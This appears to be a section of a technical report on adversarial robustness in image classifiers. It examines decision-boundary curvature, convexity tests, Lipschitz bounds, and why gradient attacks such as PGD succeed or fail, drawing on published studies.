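The argument from small output, large gradient and slow variation applies to any network that meets its conditions, but a proof for random weights doesn't show that a trained network meets them. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) makes this point and constructs a two-layer ReLU network that resists small perturbations. Each hidden unit responds to only one training example. If the inputs have length $\sqrt d$ and no two have an inner product above $d/2$ in absolute value, changing the network's prediction on any training example requires a perturbation of more than 12.5% of the input's length. The output at each training example has size 1, but the gradient's length is only $4/\sqrt d$, which is too small for a short perturbation to change the prediction.

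Vardi and colleagues then prove that training can fail to find this solution. When gradient flow on the logistic loss fits all the training data, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. They show that for any two-layer ReLU network of any width at such a point, a single perturbation can be built from the training data so that adding or subtracting it changes the network's label for every training example. If both classes make up a fixed share of the $N$ examples, the perturbation's length relative to the inputs is of order $1/\sqrt N$.

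This theorem covers training that moves the weights far from their starting values, but it restricts the data instead. If the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs is $M$, it requires

$$N\le\frac{d+1}{3(M+1)}.$$

For perfectly orthogonal inputs with CIFAR-10's dimension, this limit allows at most 1,024 examples, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If even one pair of inputs has an inner product of $d/2$, the limit falls below one example. An extension allows larger datasets by limiting only the number of examples that attain the margin exactly.

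*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) finds a similar weakness when the data form clusters whose centres are nearly uncorrelated. Gradient flow then produces two-layer ReLU networks that classify new data well but can be fooled by small perturbations, although more robust networks exist. The outcome depends on the activation function, since *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) proves that, on data of this kind, gradient flow makes a shallow network with a polynomial version of ReLU both accurate and robust.

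Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones. In MNIST experiments, Wang, Ullah and colleagues found that accuracy under attack rose as they let the weights move further from their starting values, so the lazy-training theorem's limit on weight movement seems to matter in practice.

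## What do measurements on trained classifiers show?

Measurements on trained image classifiers are evidence against both convexity and concavity. Near ordinary images, the decision boundary curves one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. Adversarial training makes networks less curved and less steep, which brings them closer to convexity but further from strong convexity. The studies described below measured logits or losses, and none tested whether a class-probability function $p_k$ is strongly convex, so a short calculation is needed to see what their results imply for $p_k$.

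### How to test each assumption

Three values of a function $f$ can be enough to refute its convexity. Take two points $u$ and $v$ with midpoint $m$. If $f$ is $\mu$-strongly convex on a region that contains the segment between them, the chord inequality gives

$$\mu\le\frac{4\,[f(u)+f(v)-2f(m)]}{\lVert u-v\rVert_2^2}.$$

A negative right-hand side rules out convexity on every such region. This midpoint test needs no derivatives, so it works for ReLU networks too.

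As shown earlier, a successful attack on a confidently classified image is enough to make $p_y$ fail this test.

Small values of $\mu$ are much harder to test. The largest $\mu$ that a probability can have on the CIFAR-10 image box is 0.0026. On a segment of length 0.01, that value would make the bracket about $6.5\times10^{-8}$, which is roughly the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers just below 1. Rounding error could hide curvature this small or make it appear where there is none.

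The input Hessian $H$ provides a test at a single point, since a direction $v$ with $v^\top Hv<0$ refutes convexity on any ball around it. Storing the whole matrix is expensive. For a 224 × 224 colour image, it has about 23 billion entries and takes up 91 gigabytes in single precision. Researchers therefore compute only products of $H$ with chosen vectors, often by comparing two gradients:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla f(x+hv)-\nabla f(x)}{h}.$$

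Repeatedly multiplying almost any starting vector by $H$ turns it towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. To find the smallest eigenvalue, one first subtracts a large enough multiple of the identity from $H$.

Comparing the gradients at $x$ and $x+hv$ can refute convexity even when $h$ is not small. For a convex function, the slope along $v$ never decreases as the input moves along $v$, so $\langle\nabla f(x+hv)-\nabla f(x),v\rangle$ can't be negative for $h>0$. The comparison also detects jumps in the gradient between a ReLU network's linear regions, which the Hessian at a point misses.

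Measuring curvature in random directions is a poor substitute for searching for negative curvature. Suppose a Hessian with 3,072 eigenvalues has one equal to $-10$ and the rest equal to $0.01$. The function is far from convex, but about 92% of random directions would show upward curvature, because most are nearly orthogonal to the eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue.

| Assumption on a region | Measurement | Result that refutes it |
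|---|---|---|
| Convexity | midpoint test, or smallest Hessian eigenvalue | a negative value |
| Strong convexity with constant $\mu$ | the same | a value below $\mu$ |
| Smoothness with constant $\beta$ | largest absolute Hessian eigenvalue, or change in gradient per unit of distance | a value above $\beta$ |
| Lipschitz values with constant $L$ | gradient norms at sampled points | a norm above $L$ |

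These tests can't confirm an assumption, however many points they check, because the function may violate it between those points. A bound computed from the network's weights can hold throughout a ball. Such bounds exist for Lipschitz constants, though they are often loose. They have been less useful for convexity. The lower limit in Singla and Feizi's Hessian bounds, described earlier, is negative or zero, so those bounds can't establish strong convexity.

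A failed convexity test also doesn't show how far the function is from convex. If no Hessian eigenvalue on a ball of radius $r$ around $x$ is below $-\kappa$, adding $\frac\kappa2\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2$ to the function makes it convex on that ball, and the added term is at most $\kappa r^2/2$. With $\kappa=0.1$ and $r=0.5$, the function is within 0.0125 of a convex one. So a useful study would report the most negative eigenvalue, not just that a negative one exists.

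### Decision boundaries bend both ways

Four studies of input curvature differ in what they measured and in whether they kept the sign of the curvature. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) examined the boundary where two logits are equal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose robustness bounds appeared earlier in this report, measured the curvature of the cross-entropy, as did *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2023).

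| Study | Networks and data | Function | Sign of curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues, 2017 | LeNet and NiN, CIFAR-10 | logit difference | kept |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | cross-entropy | kept in the plots, but the discussion is about size |
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-18, five image datasets | cross-entropy | lost by squaring |
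| Paiton and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70, CIFAR-10 | logit difference | kept |

Let $u=z_y-z_j$ be the difference between the logits of the true class and one wrong class. The boundary between the two classes is the surface $u=0$. At a point on it, the curvature in a direction $v$ that lies along the surface is

$$\frac{v^\top(\nabla^2u)\,v}{\lVert v\rVert_2^2\,\lVert\nabla u\rVert_2}.$$

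The principal curvatures are the values of this expression along certain perpendicular directions, including those of greatest and least curvature. If some are positive and others negative, $u$ is neither convex nor concave on any ball around that point. This holds under either sign convention.

Fawzi and colleagues found the nearest decision boundary point to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images, sorted the boundary's curvatures at each point, and averaged them across images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and noticeably curved in a few, with some curvatures positive and some negative. The strongly curved directions were partly the same for different images. The researchers extracted 200 shared directions from 100 training images, and the boundary was also unusually curved along the leading ones near images they had not used.

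Adversarial perturbations also lie largely along those directions. Projecting a perturbation onto the 200-dimensional space those directions span kept 64% of its length for LeNet and 60% for NiN, compared with 25% for random noise. A network can therefore look flat along nearly every random direction and still be curved along the directions an attack mostly uses.

Fawzi and colleagues also report that the boundary curves more in one direction than the other, but they are inconsistent about which. Their text gives a negative average curvature near ordinary images, while their table gives a positive average for 97% of the points with LeNet and 94% with NiN. The order in which they subtract the two classes' scores may explain the discrepancy, because swapping the classes flips every sign, and their algorithm for detecting adversarial examples does swap them. In addition, the matrix they print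 for computing the curvatures removes the gradient direction correctly only if the gradient has length 1.

Some of this asymmetry may come from measuring curvature at the boundary point nearest the image. Paiton and colleagues note that curvature of one sign is limited there. The boundary can't wrap around the image more tightly than the sphere centred on the image that passes through this point, or it would come closer somewhere else. Nothing similar limits how sharply the boundary can bulge towards the image.

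Paiton and colleagues rederived the curvature by treating the boundary as the graph of a function. They replaced ReLU with ELU, an activation function that is exponential below zero and linear above it. They call ELU twice differentiable, but its second derivative jumps at zero. This defect is much milder than that of ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

The ResNet-50 measurements covered 50 correctly classified test images and up to ten boundary points per image, each in a direction perpendicular to the others. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, whether training was ordinary or adversarial. A smaller check on WideResNet-70, with ten images and eight directions, gave largely similar curvature profiles.

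The curvature values appear only in plots, so the size of the violation is hard to judge. Each point has about 3,000 principal curvatures, most of them close to zero, and a few tiny values of the wrong sign would have little effect on an attack. But the curvature was noticeably larger in the directions that lead to nearby adversarial examples than in random directions.

### From the boundary to the class probability

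These results concern the logit difference, but on the boundary it is easy to convert them. With two classes, $p_y=\sigma(u)$, and the logistic curve has slope $1/4$ and no curvature at $u=0$. Therefore

$$\nabla^2p_y=\tfrac14\nabla^2u\qquad\text{wherever }u=0.$$

The probability $p_y$ curves up and down in the same directions as the logit difference. With ten classes, this holds approximately at boundary points where the other eight classes have negligible probability. If the curvatures at such points are larger than the approximation error, the mixed signs that Paiton and colleagues found mean that $p_y$ is neither convex nor concave, and so is not strongly convex for any $\mu>0$.

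That is indirect evidence for networks with smooth activations. For an ordinary ReLU classifier with fewer classes than pixels, no measurement is needed because the flat directions inside each linear region rule out strong convexity.

The distances to the boundary can also be used to test convexity. Paiton and colleagues found adversarial examples within an $L_2$ distance of 0.25 for 98 of 100 correctly classified test images on the ordinarily trained network and for 12 of 100 on the adversarially trained one. If the network gave an image with such an adversarial example a true-class probability above 0.75, and the point opposite the adversarial example is within the pixel range, then by the earlier midpoint argument $p_y$ is not convex on the ball of radius 0.25 around that image. For the adversarially trained network, the same argument applies, under the same conditions, to 28 of the 100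 images at radius 0.5 and 60 at radius 1.

Fawzi and colleagues ran something like a midpoint test over much longer distances. They took images that an ImageNet network assigned to the same class and checked whether random weighted averages of them stayed in that class. About 80% of the averages of two images did, but most averages of five or more did not. If a class probability were concave on a region containing the images, and at least one half at each of them, it would be at least one half at every weighted average. So if every image in a group had a probability of at least one half and an average of them changed class, the class probability was not concave on any such region.

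However, this experiment has little bearing on small attacks, because two different photographs are usually much further apart than an image and its adversarial version. The path between them can leave the class without crossing any boundary near either photograph. The 80% of paths that stayed in the class don't support concavity either, because a function can remain above one half while curving upward in some places and downward in others.

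### Adversarial training flattens the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took normally trained ResNet-18 networks and trained them further on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 or 10 through SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Continuing from the same network isolates the effect of the adversarial examples better than comparing two networks trained from scratch. They then computed the eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 random test images and averaged the sorted lists.

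Only a few eigenvalues were large before adversarial fine-tuning, which shrank them considerably. The measurements used the two-gradient formula with a finite step to capture how the gradient changes across a neighbourhood rather than at one point. For ReLU networks, the result depends on the step size. If the gradient jumps by a fixed amount at a border between linear regions, halving the step $h$ across that border doubles the measured curvature. Measured curvature also depends on the pixel scale, and is 65,025 times as large with pixels from 0 to 1 as with pixels from 0 to 255.

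Fine-tuning also brought the direction of greatest upward curvature closer to the loss gradient. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average cosine of the angle between them rose from 0.43 to 0.90, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. At 0.90, about 81% of the gradient's squared length lies along that direction. This resembles the logistic example, where the cross-entropy curves along its gradient and is flat in every other direction. It suggests that much of the curvature left after fine-tuning comes from softmax rather than from bends in the logits.

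Paiton and colleagues found the same flattening on the decision boundary. Adversarial training had a much stronger effect than the choice between their two architectures. It flattened the boundary more near ordinary images than between pairs of test images, and more in directions that lead to nearby adversarial examples than in random directions.

To test whether lower curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a network without adversarial examples, penalizing changes in its loss gradient over a short step. Its curvature profile became very similar to that of the adversarially fine-tuned network. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. So reducing curvature accounts for a good part of the benefit of adversarial training, though accuracy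 on unaltered images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%.

The activation function also affects curvature. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), activations with more curvature gave the input Hessian a larger top eigenvalue. This result bears on smoothness but not on convexity, which depends on the bottom eigenvalue.

As a network becomes flatter and all the eigenvalues approach zero, its loss approaches an affine function, which is both convex and concave. Convexity then becomes a better approximation, but strong convexity becomes a worse one because it requires every eigenvalue to stay above $\mu$.

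All four curvature studies used convolutional networks, so they provide no direct evidence about vision transformers.

### Curvature and linearity without a sign

Garg and colleagues wanted to know which training images a network memorizes. They estimated the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the loss's input Hessian from products with random vectors $v$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$:

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^2=\mathbb E_v\lVert Hv\rVert_2^2.$$

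Squaring removes the sign, so eigenvalues of 3 and $-3$ contribute equally. The calculation also drops constant factors and averages over all training epochs, so it gives each image a relative score rather than a curvature in a fixed unit.

The same products could have provided some evidence about convexity. The average of $v^\top Hv$ is the sum of the eigenvalues with their signs. A negative sum would refute convexity, but a positive sum would not establish it, because a few large positive eigenvalues can outweigh many negative ones. Garg and colleagues give this formula but chose the squared version because they were interested in the size of the curvature.

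Their results are still relevant to smoothness because they show how unevenly curvature is distributed across images. Most training images had low scores, but there was a long tail of high ones, which included rare, ambiguous and mislabelled images. In CIFAR-100, 36 of the 60 highest-scoring images were duplicates with conflicting labels, as were 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 1% of CIFAR-10, a random mislabelled image had a higher score than a random clean one 97.4% of the time.

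A single smoothness constant for a whole dataset would therefore depend on its most unusual images. It would greatly overstate the curvature for a typical photograph, while an average would greatly understate the curvature for images in the tail. These networks had fully memorized their training data, so the difference between typical and unusual images may be smaller for networks trained with more regularization.

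Another way to lose the sign is to measure how far the loss departs from its tangent. Qin and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2019. For one image, it is

$$\gamma(x)=\max_{\delta}\big|J(x+\delta)-J(x)-\langle\nabla J(x),\delta\rangle\big|,$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the perturbation budget. If $\gamma(x)$ is zero, the loss is exactly affine there, and a single FGSM step finds the best perturbation in an $L_\infty$ budget. A large value gives a lower bound on smoothness, since $\beta\ge2\gamma(x)/\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$ for the $\delta$ that attains the maximum.

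A convexity test needs the sign of the gap between a function and its tangent, which the absolute value removes. In the earlier logistic example, moving from the image to the decision boundary leaves the cross-entropy 0.60 above its tangent, as convexity requires, but leaves the true-class probability 0.41 below its tangent, so the probability is not convex. The absolute values alone would show only that the two functions are similarly non-linear.

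Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, describe this measure and explain that it was motivated by adversarial training with PGD making a network more locally linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provide an indirect check by comparing one-step and 20-step attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Before adversarial fine-tuning, the network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning, it was 61.0% and 56.9%. The extra steps lowered accuracy much less after fine-tuning, as one would expect if the gradient at the image had become a better guide to how the loss changes within the budget.

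### How steep are trained networks?

Yang and colleagues estimated a local Lipschitz constant by searching for the input near each test image that changes the network's output fastest. Their quantity is the average over test images of

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert_1}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_\infty},$$

where $f$ is the vector of outputs. The search took ten gradient steps per image. A longer search might find a steeper direction, so the results are lower bounds on the true averages.

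| Data and network | Budget $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 0.1 | 67.25 | 8.84 | 8 |
| MNIST, larger network | 0.1 | 23.06 | 6.09 | 4 |
| SVHN, WRN-40-10 | 0.031 | 149.82 | 13.03 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-40-10, augmented data | 0.031 | 425.71 | 26.23 | 16 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.005 | 32,228.51 | 287.97 | 112 |

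Adversarial training lowered the estimate in every case, and by more on the harder datasets. If the CIFAR-10 estimates were exact, then on average a perturbation within the budget could change the ten outputs by a total of at most 13.2 after ordinary training and at most 0.8 after adversarial training.

Yang and colleagues do not make clear whether $f$ consists of logits or probabilities, but it is probably logits. If it consisted of probabilities, $f$ could change by at most 2 in total across all classes, so a ratio of 32,228 would require a perturbation smaller than 0.00007 in every pixel, even though the search took steps of 0.001.

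Rescaling the logits changes their slope but not the classifier's decisions, so part of the drop in slope after adversarial training could reflect smaller logits. The table doesn't include margins to compare with the slopes.

On the augmented CIFAR-10 data, a penalty on the loss gradient at training images reduced the estimate to 28.53, nearly as low as adversarial training's 26.23. But accuracy under PGD was only 21.32% with the gradient penalty, compared with 43.51% with adversarial training. Either the margins differed, or the ten-step search missed steeper slopes in the network trained with the gradient penalty. On Restricted ImageNet, a network with a higher estimate was more accurate under attack. Its estimate was 2,144.66 and its accuracy 79.89%, while another network had an estimate of 886.75 and an accuracy of 62.07%.

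Yang and colleagues also trained a network with their own implementation of Qin and colleagues' local-linearity penalty. On the augmented CIFAR-10 data, its Lipschitz estimate was 94.68, between the estimates for ordinary and adversarial training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 91.44%, compared with 83.51% for adversarial training, but its accuracy under attack was only 22.05%. A function can stay close to its tangent and still have a large Lipschitz constant, because the tangent can be steep.

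TRADES, which trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and its perturbed version, produced the network with the lowest estimate on that dataset, 13.05, and the highest accuracy under attack, 48.58%. Overall, very steep networks were easy to fool, but among the less steep ones, a lower estimate did not reliably mean greater robustness.

### The gap between estimates and certified bounds

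A certified upper bound on the Lipschitz constant has to hold for every input in a region, so any error is an overestimate. The simplest bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. For a network with ReLU or another activation whose slope is at most 1, this is the product of the largest factors by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. This bound is quick to compute and holds over the whole input space.

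The product can be far too large, because it assumes that every layer stretches its input in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, give an extreme example with two ReLU units:

$$f(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(-1000\operatorname{ReLU}(1000x)\big).$$

The product bound is one million, but $f$ is zero everywhere. The inner unit never outputs a negative number, so the outer unit always outputs zero. Sampling gradients would give the correct Lipschitz constant here, zero, but wouldn't prove that it is correct.

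In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights going into a hidden unit by 1,000 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 1,000 doesn't change the network's output, but it can greatly increase the product bound. Part of the gap therefore comes from how the weights represent the function, rather than from the function itself.

Kuang and colleagues cite experiments on real networks from 2018 and 2019 in which the product bound was 100 times too large in one case and more than $10^{20}$ times too large in another. Overestimating the slope shrinks the certified radius described earlier by the same factor.

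*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* estimates how the error grows with depth. If the directions that neighbouring layers stretch most were independent and random, the product for a network with $L$ weight matrices would be too large by a factor of about $\pi^{L-1}$, or nearly 30,000 for ten layers. This is only a rough guide, because training adjusts real layers together, so they aren't independent.

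Tighter methods cost more, and some give up the guarantee. The same review compares several of them:

- CLEVER fits a statistical distribution to the largest gradient norms in random samples and extrapolates to the maximum. It scales well and often gives a plausible local estimate, but it certifies nothing.
- LipSDP replaces each activation with constraints on its slope and solves a convex optimization problem. It certifies an upper bound at a much higher cost than the layer product.
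- LipMIP uses integer programming to search the possible on/off patterns of a ReLU network. It finds the exact constant on a bounded region in the $L_1$ or $L_\infty$ norm, but the general problem is NP-hard.

The upper and lower estimates can be close if training keeps the layer product small from the start. Kuang and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way to 98% accuracy and showed that its Lipschitz constant lies between 5.5 and 6. The upper bound is the layer product, and the lower bound comes from a direct search for two inputs that maximize the ratio of output distance to input distance. Upper bounds for other networks with comparable accuracy range from about 50 to 500. One specially trained network on an easy dataset doesn't show that ordinary classifiers have constants this small.

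Applying such a bound to a class probability also requires a Lipschitz constant for softmax. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* shows that this constant is exactly 1/2 from the logits to the full vector of probabilities, where some earlier work had used 1. For a single class, the formula $\nabla_zp_k=p_k(e_k-p)$ gives a smaller constant, $\sqrt2/4\approx0.35$. If the MNIST network outputs logits, each of its class probabilities then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2.1. A probability of 0.99 would stay above 0.5 for every perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below 0.23, on the pixel scale used in training.

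Before training, the gap between sampled slopes and the true constant can be small. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves this for very wide networks with random weights and no biases. For perturbations measured in the $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ norm, the gradient at a single input gives the Lipschitz constant up to a fixed factor times $\sqrt{1+\ln L}$, where $L$ is now the number of hidden layers. For 50 layers, the square root is only about 2.2.

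Ignoring constants, the required width for a network with three hidden layers and CIFAR-10 inputs is more than four million units per layer. More importantly, the proof relies on the gradient having a similar length everywhere, and training can destroy that property. In Carlini and Wagner's example from the first section, sampling gradients only at the original images would have underestimated the slope by a factor of roughly 500,000.

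## Why do gradient attacks often succeed where the assumption fails?

Convexity and concavity help an attack reach the best point within its budget, but an attack succeeds at any point that the classifier gets wrong. Ordinary networks have many such points close to most images, so a gradient attack can stop at a mediocre local optimum and still succeed. A gradient attack can fail because the gradient is too small for the computer to represent, because the gradient changes too much between steps, or because the attack ends at a local optimum where the classifier is still correct. Researchers have repeatedly mistaken such failures for robustness.

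### Any adversarial example, or the best one

An attack finds an adversarial example once it pushes the loss past a threshold, even if the loss is higher elsewhere in the perturbation budget. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above $\ln 10$ (about 2.3) guarantees a misclassification, because the true class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have a higher one.

Finding the smallest perturbation or the highest loss is a global problem because it requires ruling out better points everywhere else. Proving that an image has no adversarial example within the budget is also a global problem.

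The choice of attack matters much more for finding the smallest perturbation on some networks than on others. *PDPGD* (2021) compares the average $L_2$ length of the perturbations that several attacks found on MNIST. The averages ranged only from 0.98 to 1.13 on an ordinarily trained network, but from 1.06 to 5.03 on one trained against $L_\infty$ attacks. DeepFool, the weakest attack on the second network, still found adversarial examples, but using its average to measure robustness would overstate the distance to the nearest ones almost fivefold.

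Exact solvers can find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for MNIST test images, then ran PGD from one random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded on images whose smallest perturbation was small, and succeeded less often as that perturbation grew. According to the paper, when the decision boundary is closer, more of the allowed perturbations cause misclassification, so more starting points lead to an adversarial example.

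*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes one case where a gradient attack missed an adversarial example. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1, PGD ran for 200 steps from each of ten random starts on an image of an 8, and the network still classified the worst result correctly. An exact solver found an allowed perturbation that made the network label the image a 2. The solver's example lay in a corner of the allowed region and the gradients elsewhere did not point towards it, so PGD got stuck in poor local optima.

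### A hundred thousand restarts

Mądry and colleagues looked for such hidden maxima by restarting PGD from $10^5$ random points in the $L_\infty$ budget around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran each attack until the cross-entropy levelled off. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers, on both standard and adversarially trained networks.

The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between pairs were close to 90°. The loss was convex along the line between two end points. It dropped by a constant factor in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

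That drop rules out concavity, because a concave loss could not fall below both of its end values. It is weaker evidence for convexity. The loss has to dip somewhere between two separate peaks of similar height, so measuring between peaks biases the result towards a convex shape. The measurements also cover only a few lines in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Nor do the narrow ranges show that PGD found the highest loss. Take a function of 784 pixels, each ranging from $-1$ to $1$:

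$$F(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{784}h(s_i),\qquad h(s)=\begin{cases}s^2&\text{if }s\le0,\\2s^2&\text{if }s>0.\end{cases}$$

This function is convex. Small uphill steps from a random start push each pixel to the end of its range that has the same sign as its starting value, where it adds 1 or 2 to the function with equal probability. The final values average 1,176 with a standard deviation of 14, so even the best of $10^5$ runs should reach only about 1,236. The maximum is 1,568, a third above the average, but a random start leads there with a probability of only $2^{-784}$. The end points of different runs are also nearly perpendicular, and between them the function falls to about half its value at the end points, which is still above its value at a typical random point.

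Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima of the loss could exist, but conjecture that gradient attacks won't find them. Gradient attacks may succeed so often on ordinary networks because typical local maxima are high enough to fool the classifier. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, 20 steps of PGD cut the accuracy of their two ordinarily trained networks to 0.8% and 3.5%.

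Restarts matter more when the typical local maximum is close to the threshold, because even small differences in final loss between runs can then decide whether an attack succeeds. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially on networks trained for robustness.

We can also infer little about a larger budget from a loss that levels off at a smaller one. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), two adversarially trained networks had average losses within 0.052 of each other after 20 PGD steps with a budget of 0.1, yet their accuracies under attack differed substantially at a budget of 0.2.

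### A direction that random noise misses

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether random noise also finds adversarial examples, which gradient attacks reach so easily. They computed the loss gradient once at each image and moved along that direction until the label changed, up to an $L_2$ length of 5. For each image where this attack succeeded, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was up to ten times the length of the successful attack.

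| Test images | Fooled along the gradient | Of those, also fooled by noise up to 5 times as long | Up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 89.96% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pairs of classes | 53.01% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.07% | almost none | 1.4% |

The figures for pairs of classes are medians over several two-class problems. An image counts as fooled by noise if any of its 2,000 random perturbations changed the label.

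The explanation is geometric and doesn't require convexity. If the boundary near an image is almost flat, only movement perpendicular to it counts. The gradient step goes entirely in that direction, while a random step in $d$ dimensions typically has only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length there. That is one part in 55 for CIFAR-10 and one in 388 for ImageNet. For a flat boundary at distance $r$ and noise drawn from a ball of radius $R\ge r$, Sutton and colleagues prove that one random perturbation crosses the boundary with a probability of at most

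$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\Big)^{d/2}.$$

For CIFAR-10 with $R=10r$, this is about one in ten million, so 2,000 draws should fool at most 0.02% of the images. The measured rate was 40.57%, so real boundaries are not flat planes at the distance where the gradient attack crossed them. The attack never recomputes its direction, so it may have missed a closer part of the boundary. If the nearest part were half as far away, at least one of 2,000 draws would almost certainly cross it. The boundary may also bend towards the image in other directions.

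In another model, the data reach right up to the boundary, so the probability that random noise changes a label stays above zero in any dimension. Noise testing is therefore least informative for a classifier that keeps typical images a short but definite distance from the boundary.

The one-direction attack succeeded on most images in three of the four datasets, so the gradient at the image often gives a good enough direction for an attack. This fits the earlier proof, which relies on a small output and a large, slowly varying gradient, although Sutton and colleagues did not measure those quantities.

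### Gradients too small to compute

The cross-entropy gradient shrinks to zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. With two classes, all its entries shrink by the same factor, so in exact arithmetic this would not affect an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the true class's logit leads by more than about 17, even though the logits still respond to changes in the image.

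*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma et al., 2025) reports this problem in ordinary networks trained to distinguish filled ballot bubbles from empty ones. For one image, the logits were 49.2 and $-48.6$, and the computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, so the gradient was zero. For a similar image with logits of 18.5 and $-18.1$, the smaller probability was $1.3\times10^{-16}$ and the gradient was not zero.

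The second gradient can still be badly wrong. The cross-entropy's derivatives with respect to the two logits should be equal and opposite, but computing one of them requires subtracting 1 from a probability that differs from 1 by only $1.3\times10^{-16}$. That difference is far below 32-bit precision, so rounding either makes this derivative zero or replaces it with an error much larger than the true value.

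Mahmood and colleagues attacked the networks using two scores, cross-entropy and the difference between the two logits. The table gives the networks' accuracy after the attacks on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. Some networks had trained only on clear bubbles, while others had also trained on artificial borderline marks.

| Classifier and training data | Score | 8/255 | 32/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
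| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | logit difference | 100% | 92.1% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, borderline marks added | cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, borderline marks added | logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear classifier, clear bubbles | either | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker turn any image into any other, so no classifier that recognizes both classes can really keep 100% accuracy. A properly working attack also couldn't produce the rise from 30.4% to 64.7%, because the larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one. Both errors disappear when the attack uses the logit difference as its score. But at 8/255, the first network kept 100% accuracy under either score. A vanishing gradient therefore makes a robustness result unreliable, but it doesn't prove that the classifier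 is easy to fool.

### Cross-entropy or logits?

Despite these results in favor of logits, cross-entropy can work well in a targeted attack. For a target class $t$, the earlier formula gives the gradient as a sum of $\nabla z_i-\nabla z_t$ over the other classes, each weighted by $p_i$. The weights add to $1-p_t$, which is close to 1 when the network is confident in another class. The gradient is therefore strong at the start and fades only once the network is confident in the target, after the attack has succeeded. In the earlier logistic example, the targeted gradient at the image was 55 times as long as the untargeted one.

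In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) compared scores for targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They scaled every step so that the absolute pixel changes added up to the same total. Cross-entropy took an average of 55 steps to produce the target label, compared with 80 for the target logit alone and 95 for a score based on the target logit and its strongest rival. Cross-entropy has an advantage over the target logit alone because its gradient also pushes down the logit of the class that the network currently predicts.

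Using only the sign of the cross-entropy gradient took 116 steps, but the experiment handicapped this method by giving every method's steps the same total absolute change. For a fixed total, spreading the change evenly over all pixels gives the shortest possible $L_2$ step. When every method used the same multiplier instead, the sign method was the fastest, at 80 steps, because its steps were much larger.

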